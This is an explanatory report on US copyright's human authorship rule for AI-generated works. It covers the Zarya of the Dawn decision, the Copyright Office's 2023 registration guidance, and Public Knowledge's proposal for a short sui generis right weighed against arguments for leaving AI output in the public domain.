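# Public Knowledge on copyright in AI-generated works and the human authorship rule

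## US copyright and machine-made work up to March 2023

US copyright protects only expression that a human created, a rule lawyers call the human authorship requirement. Generative AI systems can turn a short instruction, or prompt, into a finished picture, song or essay. This raises the question of whether the person who wrote the prompt owns a copyright in the result and, if not, which parts of a work made partly with AI anyone can own.

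Public Knowledge is a consumer-advocacy group in Washington, DC, that works on copyright, telecommunications and internet law. Its *Mission Statement* commits it to "balanced copyright" and to opposing policies that would shrink the public domain or limit fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In *Copyright Reform*, the group also defends the public's right to remix existing works and accuses record labels and book publishers of pushing their exclusive rights too far.

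### What copyright covers

The U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* lists paintings, photographs, songs, computer programs, books and blog posts as examples of works that copyright can protect. A work qualifies if a human author made it independently, with at least a little creativity, and fixed it in a lasting form such as paper or a computer file. Copyright covers expression, not ideas, so anyone may draw a heroine alone in an empty city, but copying one artist's drawings of her requires permission. The owner has the exclusive right to reproduce, adapt and distribute the work and to perform or display it in public, usually until seventy years after the author's death.

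Copyright arises automatically when a work is fixed, so nobody has to apply for it. Registration is the Copyright Office's record of a claim, and it is useful mostly in court. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics*, the owner of a US work needs a registration, or a refusal, before suing for infringement. A registration made within five years of publication counts as evidence that the copyright is valid, so the other side must disprove it. Owners who register before the infringement starts, or within three months of publication, can also seek legal fees and statutory damages, which do not require proof of loss. A refusal therefore leaves the claimant in a much weaker position, although a judge may still find that a copyright exists.

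Material in the public domain has no copyright owner, so anyone may copy, change or sell it. Facts and discoveries have always been in the public domain. Other works enter it when their copyright expires, as has happened to everything published in the United States before 1931. A picture with no human author would be in the public domain from the start, but Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Issues Opinion Letter on Copyright in AI-Generated Images* (2023) includes a warning that AI companies could still restrict its reuse through contracts or digital locks.

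### Who counts as an author

The oldest case that both sides draw on concerns a portrait of Oscar Wilde. The New York photographer Napoleon Sarony sued a printing company over 85,000 unauthorized copies, and the dispute became the 1884 Supreme Court case *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*. The company argued that Congress had no power to protect photographs, because the Constitution lets it protect the "writings" of "authors" and a camera merely reproduces what stands in front of it. The Court disagreed, holding that the picture embodied Sarony's own conception and that the camera was his means of carrying it out. It relied on the trial judge's finding, reproduced on the website Oscar Wilde in America, that Sarony posed Wilde, chose the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and evoked the expression. The justices left open whether a photograph could qualify if its production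 was merely mechanical and involved no originality. Artists who use AI compare their choices with Sarony's, while their opponents reply that a prompt leaves most of the posing and lighting to the machine.

In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the Supreme Court considered how much creativity a work needs to be protected by copyright. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, published a directory of its subscribers, and Feist copied listings from it into a directory for a larger area. The Court held that Rural's work in collecting the names and numbers did not entitle it to copyright. Facts have no author, and alphabetical order is too obvious to count as creative. A work needs only a "modicum" of creativity, but effort cannot replace it. The Court also confirmed that the selection and arrangement of material can be protected even when the material itself cannot.

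*Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), or *CCNV v. Reid*, concerned a commissioned sculpture whose copyright both the client and the sculptor claimed. A Washington group that campaigned for homeless people had asked the sculptor James Earl Reid for a Nativity scene with a homeless family in place of the Holy Family. The group supplied the concept and the title, showed Reid how people on the street lie on steam grates to keep warm, and insisted on a shopping cart for the family's belongings when he proposed suitcases or shopping bags. The Supreme Court held that Reid was not the group's employee and that its control over such details did not make him one. The justices wrote that, as a general rule, the author is the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". They left the lower courts to decide whether the group had contributed enough to be a joint author,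 so the case leaves open joint authorship for a client who does some of the making.

A client can also become the legal author of a commissioned work under the "work made for hire" rule. This requires a written agreement, and the work must be one of nine listed kinds, which include translations and contributions to films but not sculptures.

*Naruto v. Slater* concerned photographs taken by a macaque. In 2011, the monkey seized photographer David Slater's camera in Indonesia and took hundreds of pictures of itself. Slater claimed the copyright when the pictures spread online. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosted one of them, answered that a photograph without a human creator was in the public domain. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sued in 2015 on behalf of the monkey, which it called Naruto, and lost. Authors Alliance noted that the trial judge thought Congress might be able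 to let animals own copyrights, even though the current Copyright Act does not.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals affirmed the result in 2018, holding that the Act gives animals no right to sue. It pointed to statutory words such as "widow" and "children", which imply that authors are human. Neither court decided whether Slater owned the pictures. The case is therefore good authority against a non-human owner, but much weaker authority against a person who starts a process and claims its output, as someone who prompts an AI system does.

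### Zarya of the Dawn

The Copyright Office first applied these principles in detail to a work combining human and AI material when it considered *Zarya of the Dawn*, an eighteen-page comic by the artist Kris Kashtanova. Kashtanova wrote the story and made the pictures with Midjourney, a program that generates images from text. Kashtanova applied for registration on September 15, 2022, and the Office granted it. According to PatentNext's *US Copyright Office Partially Allows Registration of Work Having AI-Generated Images*, the application listed Kashtanova as the author of a "comic book" and did not mention AI.

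Kashtanova announced the registration on Instagram and maintained that they had been open with the Office about their method. However, the Office learned that Kashtanova had used Midjourney only from a reporter who had seen the posts, according to Oropallo and Dorchak (2023) in *Sorry HAL, You Cannot Be an Author*. On October 28 the Office told Kashtanova that it would cancel the registration unless they could justify it.

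Kashtanova's lawyers replied in November with two arguments, summarized in *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. They mainly argued that Kashtanova had authored everything and that Midjourney was a tool like a camera. They said Kashtanova's prompts had determined the poses, the points of view and the placement of elements in each picture, much as a photographer frames a subject. They added that Kashtanova had steered the program through hundreds of intermediate versions to reach the intended image and had retouched some results in Photoshop. Their fallback argument was that the comic as a whole was a protectable compilation even if the pictures had no protection.

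The Office decided the matter in a letter of February 21, 2023, which considered each part of the comic separately. Kashtanova had written all of the text without AI, so the Office recognized them as its author.

Kashtanova also kept copyright in the page layout. Kashtanova had chosen, cropped, framed and ordered the pictures and combined them with the words to tell a story, and the Office found this selection and arrangement creative enough to satisfy *Feist*. Such protection is thin, because it would cover reprinting the comic page by page but not copying a single picture.

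Kashtanova lost on the individual images. Midjourney starts from random visual noise and refines it into a picture, so the same prompt can lead to many different results. The Office concluded that users cannot foresee what they will get and that their prompts work as suggestions, not orders. *Potential Implications of US Copyright Office Determination on AI-Generated Work* (Ferraro, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the Office's examples: Kashtanova asked for "dark skin hands holding an old photograph", but had no control over the exact shape of the hands, how they held the photograph or what it showed. Because of this "significant distance" between prompt and picture, the Office did not regard Kashtanova as the "master mind" behind the images, a phrase courts use for the person with creative control of a work. It compared Kashtanova to a client who gives a hired artist general directions,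 as in *CCNV v. Reid*. The Office did not dispute the hours Kashtanova had spent on revisions, but under *Feist* that time could not make them an author.

Two of the pictures had been edited in Photoshop. In one, Kashtanova had touched up Zarya's lips and mouth. The Office compared the versions before and after and found the changes "too minor and imperceptible" to count as creative, as quoted by Gizmodo. The other picture, on page 12, shows an elderly woman whose face Kashtanova said they had aged by changing lines, shapes and gradients. The Office accepted that substantial edits of this kind could be human authorship, but it had no copy of the unedited image and so could not judge Kashtanova's contribution.

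The Office then canceled the registration and issued a narrower one that covers the text and the selection and arrangement of text and pictures, but expressly excludes the artwork that Midjourney generated. Kashtanova welcomed the outcome as proof that the comic would stay registered. Ferraro and colleagues thought that others could probably copy the illustrations of Zarya but perhaps not the whole character, because her personality comes partly from Kashtanova's text. They relied on a ruling that the early Sherlock Holmes stories were free to use but that traits that first appeared in later stories remained under copyright.

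Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* objected to the Office's stress on prediction, arguing that prediction is different from control and that artists often cannot predict the results they control. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, yet nobody doubts that he was the author of his canvases. This is a fair criticism of the letter's wording, but it weakens the conclusion less, because Pollock applied the paint himself, whereas Kashtanova described a picture and a program filled in the rest. A harder problem for artists was knowing how much human involvement was enough. IPWatchdog's *Recognizing AI-Assisted Art* (2023) inferred that the Office must believe some degree would suffice, but the letter did not specify one. The Office did say that other AI systems might work differently from Midjourney. Cooley listed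 further questions the Office had not reached, including whether a user and an AI company could be co-authors and what happens when users put their own images into a prompt.

### The registration guidance of March 2023

Three weeks later, on March 16, the U.S. Copyright Office published a general policy, *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023). Applicants had begun to name AI systems as authors or co-authors, and the Office had already refused to register an image that Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, said a machine had made on its own.

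The test comes from a question the Office first asked in 1965 about early computers. The Office considers whether the work is basically a human one, with the computer as an assisting instrument, or whether the machine conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship", meaning the literary, artistic or musical expression, or the selection and arrangement. The answer depends on how the tool operates and how the person used it, so the Office decides case by case.

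A prompt alone does not satisfy the human authorship rule. A user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare can expect a recognizable one, but the system determines the rhymes, the words of each line and the structure. The Office again compared prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist. Follow-up prompts give the user more influence, but the legal result is the same because the system still determines how to carry them out. Even if a prompt is creative enough to have its own copyright, that copyright does not extend to the output. The Office based these conclusions on its understanding of the technology then available, and Ferraro and colleagues took that wording as a sign that a system with finer controls might lead to a different result.

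The Office will still register a person's creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material, or changes to it that are original enough in themselves, but the underlying material stays unprotected. In a 1997 precedent, the Ninth Circuit protected the human selection and arrangement of messages in a book that its believers attributed to spiritual beings, but not the messages themselves. Using ordinary tools does not affect authorship, so a guitarist who uses effects pedals is still the author of the recording, and an artist who edits a picture in Photoshop is still its author. Edits made with Photoshop's own AI features are subject to the same test as other AI-generated material.

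Applicants must disclose AI-generated material that is more than minimal. In a June 2023 webinar, transcribed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), officials explained that the test is whether the material would be copyrightable if a person had made it. If an artist draws a car and a deer and has AI add the forest around them, the artist must disclose the forest, because a hand-drawn one would qualify for copyright. An artist who draws the whole scene and uses AI only to sharpen it or turn the background from green to blue has nothing to disclose. An author can also avoid the issue by registering the human version first. For example, a novelist who writes in Spanish and translates the book into English with AI can register the Spanish text, and anyone who copies the translation will also infringe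 that text.

Applicants disclaim AI-generated material by stating in the application that their claim does not include it. They use the Standard Application, because the Office's other forms have no space for a disclaimer. They describe the human contribution under "Author Created" and briefly describe the AI-generated part under "Material Excluded". They should not name the AI system or its maker as an author merely because they used the tool. Applicants who are unsure may state that the work contains AI-generated material and wait for the Office to contact them. Officials said at the webinar that disclosure only occasionally led to a refusal, though they had seen fewer than a hundred such claims by then.

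The rules also applied to earlier filings. Applicants with pending claims had to tell the Office about any AI-generated material they had left out of the form, and owners who already held a certificate had to correct it by filing a supplementary registration. The Office can cancel a registration if the owner leaves out essential information, as it had done with Kashtanova's. A court can also disregard a registration in an infringement suit if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the claim had it known the truth.

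## What Public Knowledge said in 2023 about who is the author

Public Knowledge gave the Copyright Office its views on AI authorship twice in 2023. John Bergmayer (2023), the group's legal director, spoke on May 17 at a listening session on films and video games. On October 30, Garcia and Rose (2023), two of the group's policy lawyers, answered the Office's Notice of Inquiry, a call for written comments on AI and copyright, in *Comments of Public Knowledge*. Bergmayer mainly defended artists who work with AI. Garcia and Rose were more concerned with how anyone could administer a rule that divides a work into human and machine parts.

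### Bergmayer's change of mind

Bergmayer told the Office that he had expected AI tools to produce poor imitations and remixes of existing work. He had also assumed that copyright should not apply unless a human took part in creating the specific work. After trying the tools and seeing what "more talented people" had done with them, he concluded that artists were using AI to make interesting work of all kinds and that they "deserve copyright protection for their work".

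This was a change of mind about the tools more than about the law. Bergmayer did not suggest that a machine could be an author, or that someone should own output that no person had shaped. He also did not say how much an artist must contribute. He said that rights in AI-assisted works would depend on the facts and were hard to analyze in the abstract. His remarks therefore leave open whether prompts alone can make someone an author, the point Kashtanova had lost on three months earlier.

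Some speakers at the session went further, according to Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Hosts Listening Session on Copyright in AI-Generated Audiovisual Works* (2023). The representative of Roblox, an online gaming platform, saw human creativity in selecting the best output. Inworld AI, which makes software for AI characters, compared AI tools to a camera or a paintbrush. Groups representing writers and directors feared that AI-made works would devalue human ones. Bergmayer personally supported the Writers Guild of America, then on strike, in its demand that AI remain a tool for writers and not replace them. Giving users the rights does not by itself prevent replacement, because a studio that replaces its artists with an AI system is also a user.

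### Authors, owners and terms of service

Bergmayer said that any rights in the output belong to the users of AI tools, not the companies that build them. Adobe does not own the pictures people make with Photoshop, and in his view Midjourney and OpenAI have no better claim to what their customers make. The Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance treats toolmakers the same way.

He added that terms and conditions cannot change who the legal author of a work is. The author creates the work and normally owns the copyright at first, but can sell it or sign it away. The registration form therefore asks for both the author and the claimant, the person who claims to own the copyright. Even after a novelist sells a copyright to a publisher, its term depends on when the novelist dies. An AI company could write terms under which users hand over their copyrights, but this would make it the owner, not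 the author. The work-made-for-hire rule is an exception, but it would rarely help a toolmaker, since people who make pictures for themselves are not working on commission for Midjourney.

If a picture has no human author, the AI company has no copyright in it to give away, and even a generous clause saying that the user owns the picture does not stop strangers from copying it. WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* describes a lawsuit that depends on this point. The game company Do Big used an AI-generated character called Tung Tung Sahur. Instead of paying Mementum Lab for a license, Do Big went to court, arguing that the character has no human author and that Mementum therefore has no rights to license.

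An artist who counts as the author still gets only a narrow right. Bergmayer compared AI users to photographers, who cannot stop others from photographing the same subject. One user cannot stop another from using a tool in a similar way. If two people ask Midjourney for an astronaut on a horse, both may publish what they get, because copyright covers neither the idea nor the method. Copying the finished picture is different, since a photographer can prevent that. Bergmayer also wanted to apply existing law to AI output, so that a picture infringes if it is substantially similar to a work in the training data. He opposed letting anyone own a general style.

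### How far the Photoshop comparison holds

The comparison is a good argument against treating toolmakers as authors, but it does not prove that the user is the author, because a picture may have no author. An artist who paints in Photoshop decides where each line goes and what color it is, whereas someone who types a prompt leaves most of those decisions to the system.

Courts faced a similar problem long before generative AI, when one person described a work and another made it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over an AI-generated picture, cites several such cases. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman who told programmers what her company needed, but did none of the coding, was not an author of the program. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a drafting firm a thumbnail sketch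 of a floor plan and approved the result, and he was not an author either. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), however, Andrien had assembled a set of maps and directed a printer in detail as it combined them. The court held that he could be the author because the printer had only transcribed his expression without changing its substance.

Ordinary Photoshop is like Andrien's printer, since it carries out decisions the artist has already made. A text-to-image system is more like the programmers in *Payday*, because it turns a description into expression the user did not specify. Bergmayer's comparison fails on this test for a person who only writes prompts.

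Zachary Cooper, a legal scholar and musician, objects that this reasoning treats software as if it were a person. He spoke on a panel that Gates, Backman and colleagues published as *My Own Three Hands* (2025). In his view a machine never makes anything; a human makes things with it, so the human should be the author. But the law does not require every picture to have an author, so a user may not qualify even if no one else does. Gili Karev, a lawyer on the same panel, gave an example that is harder for the Office to answer. A passerby who accidentally captures something striking on camera may get a copyright, while an artist who writes hundreds of detailed prompts does not. Her example suggests that the law sets a very low bar for photographers, but it does not show that describing a picture is the same as making it.

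Cooper was more persuasive about the variety of AI tools. A musician can sing a guitar solo and have AI turn the voice into a guitar. The melody and timing still come from the singer, much as Bergmayer's comparison assumes. But if the musician records a song and asks AI to add the drums, the system composes that part. Photoshop now has generative features too, so it is hard to tell from the program alone who made the expressive choices.

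### Clear ends and an unclear middle

In Question 18, the Office asked whether a person using generative AI should ever count as the author of the output, and whether choosing the training material or writing a series of prompts would be enough. Garcia and Rose answered that the law is clear in principle but "unworkable" in practice. They saw unusual agreement that a work AI makes entirely, with minimal human input, gets no copyright, and that a human work with minor AI assistance does. Most works fall between these two cases, and Garcia and Rose found no clear answer for them.

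Garcia and Rose called the Copyright Office's refusal to protect AI-generated elements "doctrinally sound", but said that it "raises endless enforcement questions". Public Knowledge therefore accepted the rule under which Kashtanova had lost protection for the Midjourney pictures. That is consistent with Bergmayer's remarks if the protection artists deserve covers only their own contribution and not everything the program returns, though neither document says so directly. Garcia and Rose did not say whether a long series of prompts could ever be enough to make someone an author.

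Public Knowledge pointed out that artists had used AI for years. By its account, filmmakers have staged large battles with the Massive software since 2003, and David Bowie generated lyrics with a custom program, the Verbasizer, as early as 1995. Musicians have also used Vocaloid, which synthesizes singing, and Adaptiverb, which uses machine learning to shape the echo on a recording. These tools do very different jobs. Adaptiverb alters a sound the musician has already made, so it resembles the guitar pedals that the Office treats as ordinary equipment. A lyric generator supplies words, and the songwriter's claim would depend on what he fed into it and how he chose and changed the results. The examples show how hard the middle cases are, but they do not show that the Office's rule is wrong.

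The film and game companies had raised the same practical problem in May. According to Authors Alliance, the Motion Picture Association argued that AI was built into many editing tools and that minor uses should not trigger disclosure. Roblox said a developer would struggle to disclaim particular lines among the thousands in a game. A game developer predicted that AI would become so common in consumer software that disclosure would be impossible. The Office's 2026 brief partly resolves Roblox's concern, because a disclaimer can be as short as "some preexisting material" and need not list every line. But a disclaimer that short gives a court little information about which lines the developer wrote.

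### Asking applicants to show their work

Question 19 was whether Congress should revise the Copyright Act to clarify the human authorship requirement. Garcia and Rose thought the Act and the cases already made the requirement clear, but only in the abstract. They wrote that the "most appropriate option" for applying it would be to make applicants "show their work" through records of how they made each piece. Procreate, a drawing app, records videos of the drawing process by default. But Garcia and Rose doubted that requiring such records was practical, because creative software varies so much that many applicants might lack the technical means. They did not specify what a record should contain or whether every applicant would need one. They suggested that policymakers look beyond doctrine to registration rules and to systems outside copyright.

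A process record would let an examiner check what the person did instead of relying on the applicant's disclosure. The Office lacked such evidence for the elderly woman in *Zarya of the Dawn* and for *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a Midjourney image by Jason Allen that won an art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Allen had edited the image in Photoshop, but *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* (Ladhani, 2026) reports that the Office's review board didn't have enough evidence to decide whether his edits deserved copyright.

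The AI company Invoke obtained copyright registration for *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by documenting how its head, Kent Keirsey, made the picture. Keirsey generated an image from a prompt, then repeatedly chose areas for the software to redraw and selected among the results. Invoke filed the picture to test what copyright would protect, and the Copyright Office refused it in August 2024 for lack of human authorship. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement* (2025), Invoke replied with a time-lapse video and an explanation of Keirsey's role. The Office registered the work on January 30, 2025.

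The finished picture alone would not have been enough to support registration. Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) notes that Keirsey's changes took ten minutes and made little visible difference. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) concludes that the threshold for creative arrangement is not high. But Invoke had lawyers and its own software, so its success does not show that a freelance illustrator could do the same. It also had a commercial reason to stress the value of records, because it announced the registration together with Provenance Records, a tool that helps artists document their process (Invoke, 2025).

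Records can show what a person did, but not whether it was enough to make them the author. Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. A complete log could have proved that number and shown what he asked for, but the Office would still have held that prompts do not make him the author of the image. Records can also be incomplete. A video of someone drawing on a tablet will not show that they are copying an AI-generated picture from another screen.

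### Hidden uses of AI

Allen's application, filed in September 2022, named him as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Office learned that he had used Midjourney because the picture had made national news, according to its 2026 brief. When the examiner asked for his prompts, Allen refused to provide them and described them only in general terms. The examiner still saw "new creative authorship" in his edits and offered to consider registration if he limited his claim to them. Allen declined, and the Office rejected his application.

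Publicity exposed the use of AI in both Allen's and Kashtanova's cases. The U.S. Copyright Office also found applicants who had not disclosed AI use on the form but had named an AI system in the work's title or acknowledgments. An unknown artist who doesn't disclose it anywhere is much harder to catch, since the Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies largely on what applicants tell it. By January 2026 it had registered thousands of works made with AI, compared with hundreds a year earlier. Many people are evidently willing to disclose their use of AI, but those figures don't measure how many conceal it.

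Ladhani warns that uncertainty about the rules may lead some creators to hide their use of AI and others to avoid the technology. Cooper thinks the rule rewards the wrong people, because someone who generates an ordinary picture can claim to have drawn it, while an artist who uses AI to make something otherwise impossible cannot easily hide it. Cooper predicts that if Allen loses, nobody in Allen's position will admit to hundreds of prompts again. These are predictions, but applicants do have an incentive to hide their use of AI, because disclosing it can only reduce what they own.

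Honest people can also make mistakes about how they used AI. Cooper imagines an artist who finds an old hard drive with three hundred pictures on it and cannot remember which steps involved AI. He says regulators must either "track them or trust them", and he considers tracking an artist's whole creative process surveillance.

A court challenge to a registration may expose a false claim. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), which did not involve AI, a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material. But Karev expects challenges over AI to be difficult, because the defendant would have to prove that the author used AI, failed to disclaim it, and is suing over the part that AI made. The evidence may also be gone, since OpenAI normally erases deleted ChatGPT conversations after thirty days. Dori Hanswirth, another lawyer on the panel,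 thought defendants should still demand an author's files, which would give authors a reason to keep good records.

Some publishers already collect such records. Maria Backman, a lawyer at an educational publisher, said her company follows its illustrators' work through successive sketches and requires authors by contract to disclose AI use. She doubted that such close supervision would work on a larger scale. Ladhani thinks it is reasonable to demand detailed evidence when the human contribution is not visible in the finished work. That narrower duty would cover people like Allen and Keirsey, whose use of AI the Office knows about, but not an applicant who denies using it. To reach that applicant, the Office would have to ask everyone for records, and Garcia and Rose feared that many could not provide them.

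## Public Knowledge's proposal for a shorter right, and the public domain alternative

Question 20 of the Notice of Inquiry asked whether legal protection for AI-generated material was desirable, and whether AI developers needed it as an incentive. Garcia and Rose called the subject a "conundrum" and did not answer yes or no. They wrote mostly about people who sell creative work for a living and the companies that buy it.

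### Few buyers and many sellers

Garcia and Rose described a market in which a few large companies buy creative work from many competing sellers, so the buyers largely set the price. Economists call the extreme case, with a single buyer, a monopsony. Novelists and musicians usually count as independent contractors and cannot bargain collectively. Creative workers also earn less than average and are more often unemployed.

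Garcia and Rose expected AI to help the big buyers of creative work most in the short to medium term. Labels, publishers and studios could flood a crowded market with cheap substitutes, "new" music from dead artists and sequel scripts for existing franchises. AI was already taking over some work on book covers and video game objects. At the Copyright Office's public sessions, major trade groups had spoken mildly about AI, while independent artists repeatedly warned that it could replace them. The evidence came mainly from news reports of the previous year, which showed that replacement had begun but not how many people had lost work.

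Garcia and Rose wanted any regulation of the market to give creative workers most of the gains from AI. They considered registration an important policy tool but did not expect it to achieve this alone. They also recommended competition policy, labor law, a stronger social safety net and unions, and praised the Writers Guild for seeking contract terms that limit how studios and writers use AI.

### A right of five or ten years

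Question 20.1 was whether any protection should be copyright or a sui generis right, a separate legal right for one kind of material. Garcia and Rose thought a sui generis right for "GAI-enabled work" (GAI is generative AI) was "worth exploring". It might last five or ten years from publication, perhaps with an option to renew. Registration would be faster and cheaper, and applicants would have to document less about which parts came from AI. In exchange, owners would accept the short term and limited damages.

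The lighter paperwork responds to Public Knowledge's worry that many artists could not produce full process records. A short term also reduces the harm from mistakes. If an examiner wrongly accepts a machine-made picture as human work, the public loses the use of it for a decade instead of a century.

Garcia and Rose believed that such a system could also suit people who never use AI. Copyright gives every creator the same sweeping rights and penalties, whether or not they want them. A photographer who hopes to sell a news picture this week, for example, may have little use for a right that lasts until seventy years after her death.

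But cheaper registration would need funding. In July 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) sent Congress its first proposed fee change since 2020, which would recover more of the Office's costs and adjust fees for inflation.

For damages, Garcia and Rose turned to the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal inside the Copyright Office that Congress created in 2020 as a voluntary alternative to federal court. According to the Board, three copyright experts decide cases online, and nobody needs a lawyer. Claimants pay $40 to file and another $60 if the case goes ahead. The Board's *CCB Statistics and FAQs* (2025) shows that 65% of claimants up to March 2025 represented themselves, and that 38% of claims concerned pictorial, graphic or sculptural works. The Board therefore already serves many of the people Garcia and Rose had in mind.

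Nobody can seek more than $30,000 in total, according to the Board's website. The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, limits statutory damages to $15,000 per work if the owner registered in time, or to $7,500 per work and $15,000 per proceeding if the owner registered late. The per-work limits stay the same however many times someone infringes a work, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Claims Board Handbook* (2024).

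Claimants filed just over 1,700 claims between June 2022 and February 2026, so a popular new right could greatly increase the Board's workload. The Office has asked Congress to let a single officer decide standard cases, which would allow the Board to handle more of them, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Report* (2026).

### A book cover published in 2027

Suppose an illustrator draws a lighthouse keeper for the cover of a novel and has an AI system paint the storm behind him. She publishes the cover on March 1, 2027, and registers it at once, but excludes the storm from her claim. A shop later sells posters of the cover without permission. If she dies in 2067, her copyright in the drawing of the keeper lasts through 2137, while the storm has no copyright.

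The table compares her position under ordinary copyright and under the proposal. It is based on the Board's current limits, because Garcia and Rose gave no amounts, and on the assumption that the new right would apply to her cover.

| | Ordinary copyright in federal court | Proposed right before the Claims Board |
|---|---|---|
| End of protection | December 31, 2137 | March 1, 2032 or 2037, unless renewed |
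| Statutory damages, timely registration | $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 for deliberate copying | Up to $15,000 |
| Statutory damages, late registration | None | Up to $7,500 |
| Actual damages and the shop's profits | No cap | Up to $30,000 |

The ordinary federal range comes from a law firm's guide, *Copyright Infringement Damages*, and the higher figure comes from the Board. Copyright Alliance's *15 Things You Need to Know* explains the difference for late registration. The Board may not consider whether the shop copied deliberately, so the same limits apply either way. Garcia and Rose did not say how long a renewal would last, but one as long as the original term would extend the right to 2037 or 2047.

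Copyright owners can already use the Board, so access to it would not be a new benefit. Making it the only place where the illustrator could enforce her right would be a bigger change, but Garcia and Rose did not say whether they wanted that. Anyone who faces a claim before the Board can opt out. The owner of an ordinary copyright can then sue in federal court, but the owner of a right that only the Board enforced would have no other way to enforce it. Congress could not easily make participation compulsory. The Copyright Claims Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes the opt-out to the constitutional guarantees of a jury trial and due process.

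### Who would qualify

Garcia and Rose never defined "GAI-enabled work". If the right covered only the illustrator's lighthouse keeper, she would get cheaper registration but no new protection. If it also covered the AI-generated storm, it would protect expression that no person had made.

Their wording suggests that at least some AI-generated parts would qualify. The question was about AI-generated material, and they expected that people might sue over a work's "AI components." But they described AI as a tool used by individual creators, which suggests that a person would have to contribute something. They set no minimum contribution, so it is unclear whether a picture made entirely by a machine from a one-line prompt would qualify.

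A low threshold could help the companies Garcia and Rose were worried about. The proposal doesn't reserve the right for individuals, so a publisher could generate thousands of covers and register them with little paperwork. Five or ten years might be long enough to earn most of what a cover or a pop song will ever make. Garcia and Rose also left open who would own the right, which uses it would forbid, and whether artists would have to give up ordinary copyright in their own contributions to get it.

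### Does the proposal fit the rest of the comment?

Garcia and Rose answered Question 5, on whether generative AI called for new legislation, by saying that existing copyright law was "generally suited" to the challenges. They thought new copyright legislation would be a mistake if it tried to fix the wider economic problems of creative work, or made the law less permissive of learning, sharing and fair use. But they favored a federal right of publicity, which would help people act against unauthorized uses of their likeness, such as deepfakes and voice models.

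The wording of that answer is therefore compatible with a limited right outside copyright. Such a right fits well if artists choose it in place of full copyright, because the public could then use their work freely much sooner. The fit is poor if the right covers material that nobody owns now, such as the illustrator's storm, which anyone may copy today. Even a five-year right would take that freedom away, which would also be hard to reconcile with Public Knowledge's stated mission of opposing policies that shrink the public domain.

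Garcia and Rose cited the Copyright Office's 2022 advice against special rights for news publishers. They used it to argue that expanding copyright limits free expression and does not necessarily help an important activity in trouble. The same objection applies to a new right in AI output, and they did not explain why their proposal would be an exception.

### The case for the public domain

Creative Commons, the nonprofit that publishes free copyright licenses, argues that the purpose of copyright is to foster human creativity. It sees no reason to restrict public use of a work that involved none. In *This Is Not a Bicycle* (2023), it gives the example of a picture that the image generator DALL-E 2 made from the single word "bicycle", and describes the person who typed the word as "mostly a spectator". If nobody owns such a picture, other people can adapt and share it without worrying about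 infringement.

Creative Commons accepts copyright in works made with AI where a person's creative choices show in the final output, though it acknowledges that deciding which works qualify will be hard. For works with little human creativity, its *Understanding CC Licenses and Generative AI* (2023) recommends CC0, a tool for giving up whatever rights one may have. This is useful because a stranger usually cannot tell from a picture whether anyone owns it. In its answer to the Notice of Inquiry, Creative Commons also opposed giving AI developers copyright in their systems' output, arguing that copyright in the code already gives them enough incentive.

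The writer Cory Doctorow makes a labor argument in Pluralistic's *Everything Made By an AI Is In the Public Domain*, written in August 2023, a week after a federal judge upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register Stephen Thaler's machine-made picture. Doctorow believes studios would love to replace writers with software but value copyright even more. If a studio released an AI-made film, anyone could copy it, sell it or make a sequel. He argues that studios will therefore keep paying people, and that the striking writers had gained leverage. He expects little from giving creators more rights, because the few big buyers will force them to sign those rights away. He compares it to giving extra lunch money to a child whose bullies take it every day.

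The leverage this gives writers depends on how much human work a studio needs to own something valuable. A studio can hire one writer to revise an AI-generated script and own the revisions. Under the Copyright Office's rules, a film with AI-generated effects is still protected as a whole, so a studio could replace its effects artists and lose only the separate rights in the effects. A publisher risks even less with an AI-generated cover, because the novel inside is still under copyright. Doctorow's argument is strongest for works that AI makes almost entirely, and weak for the covers and game objects that Garcia and Rose mentioned.

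Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants protection. Elmahjub, a law professor at Qatar University, treats the public domain as the starting point and copyright as an exception that must earn its place. He tests raw AI output against the usual justifications for copyright:

- **Incentives.** A machine needs none, its developers already have plenty, and a user may contribute very little.
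- **Reward for labor.** A user who refines prompts may work hard, but the labor goes into steering a system that determines the final expression.
- **Personality.** Copyright can protect a work as an extension of its author's self, but the output comes from a statistical process.

Elmahjub would still protect a person's original edits and arrangement. He adds that a right in the output would not compensate the artists whose work trained the system, because the right would go to the user.

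He also rejects compromises such as a thin or sui generis right unless their supporters can show a clear market failure. Even a weak right burdens later artists, who must find out who owns a picture and whether they need permission. Public Knowledge's proposal does not meet this standard, since Garcia and Rose identified no works that people would not make without it. They did identify a mismatch between full copyright and what many creators need. Congress could address part of that by making registration cheaper, without giving anyone rights in AI output.

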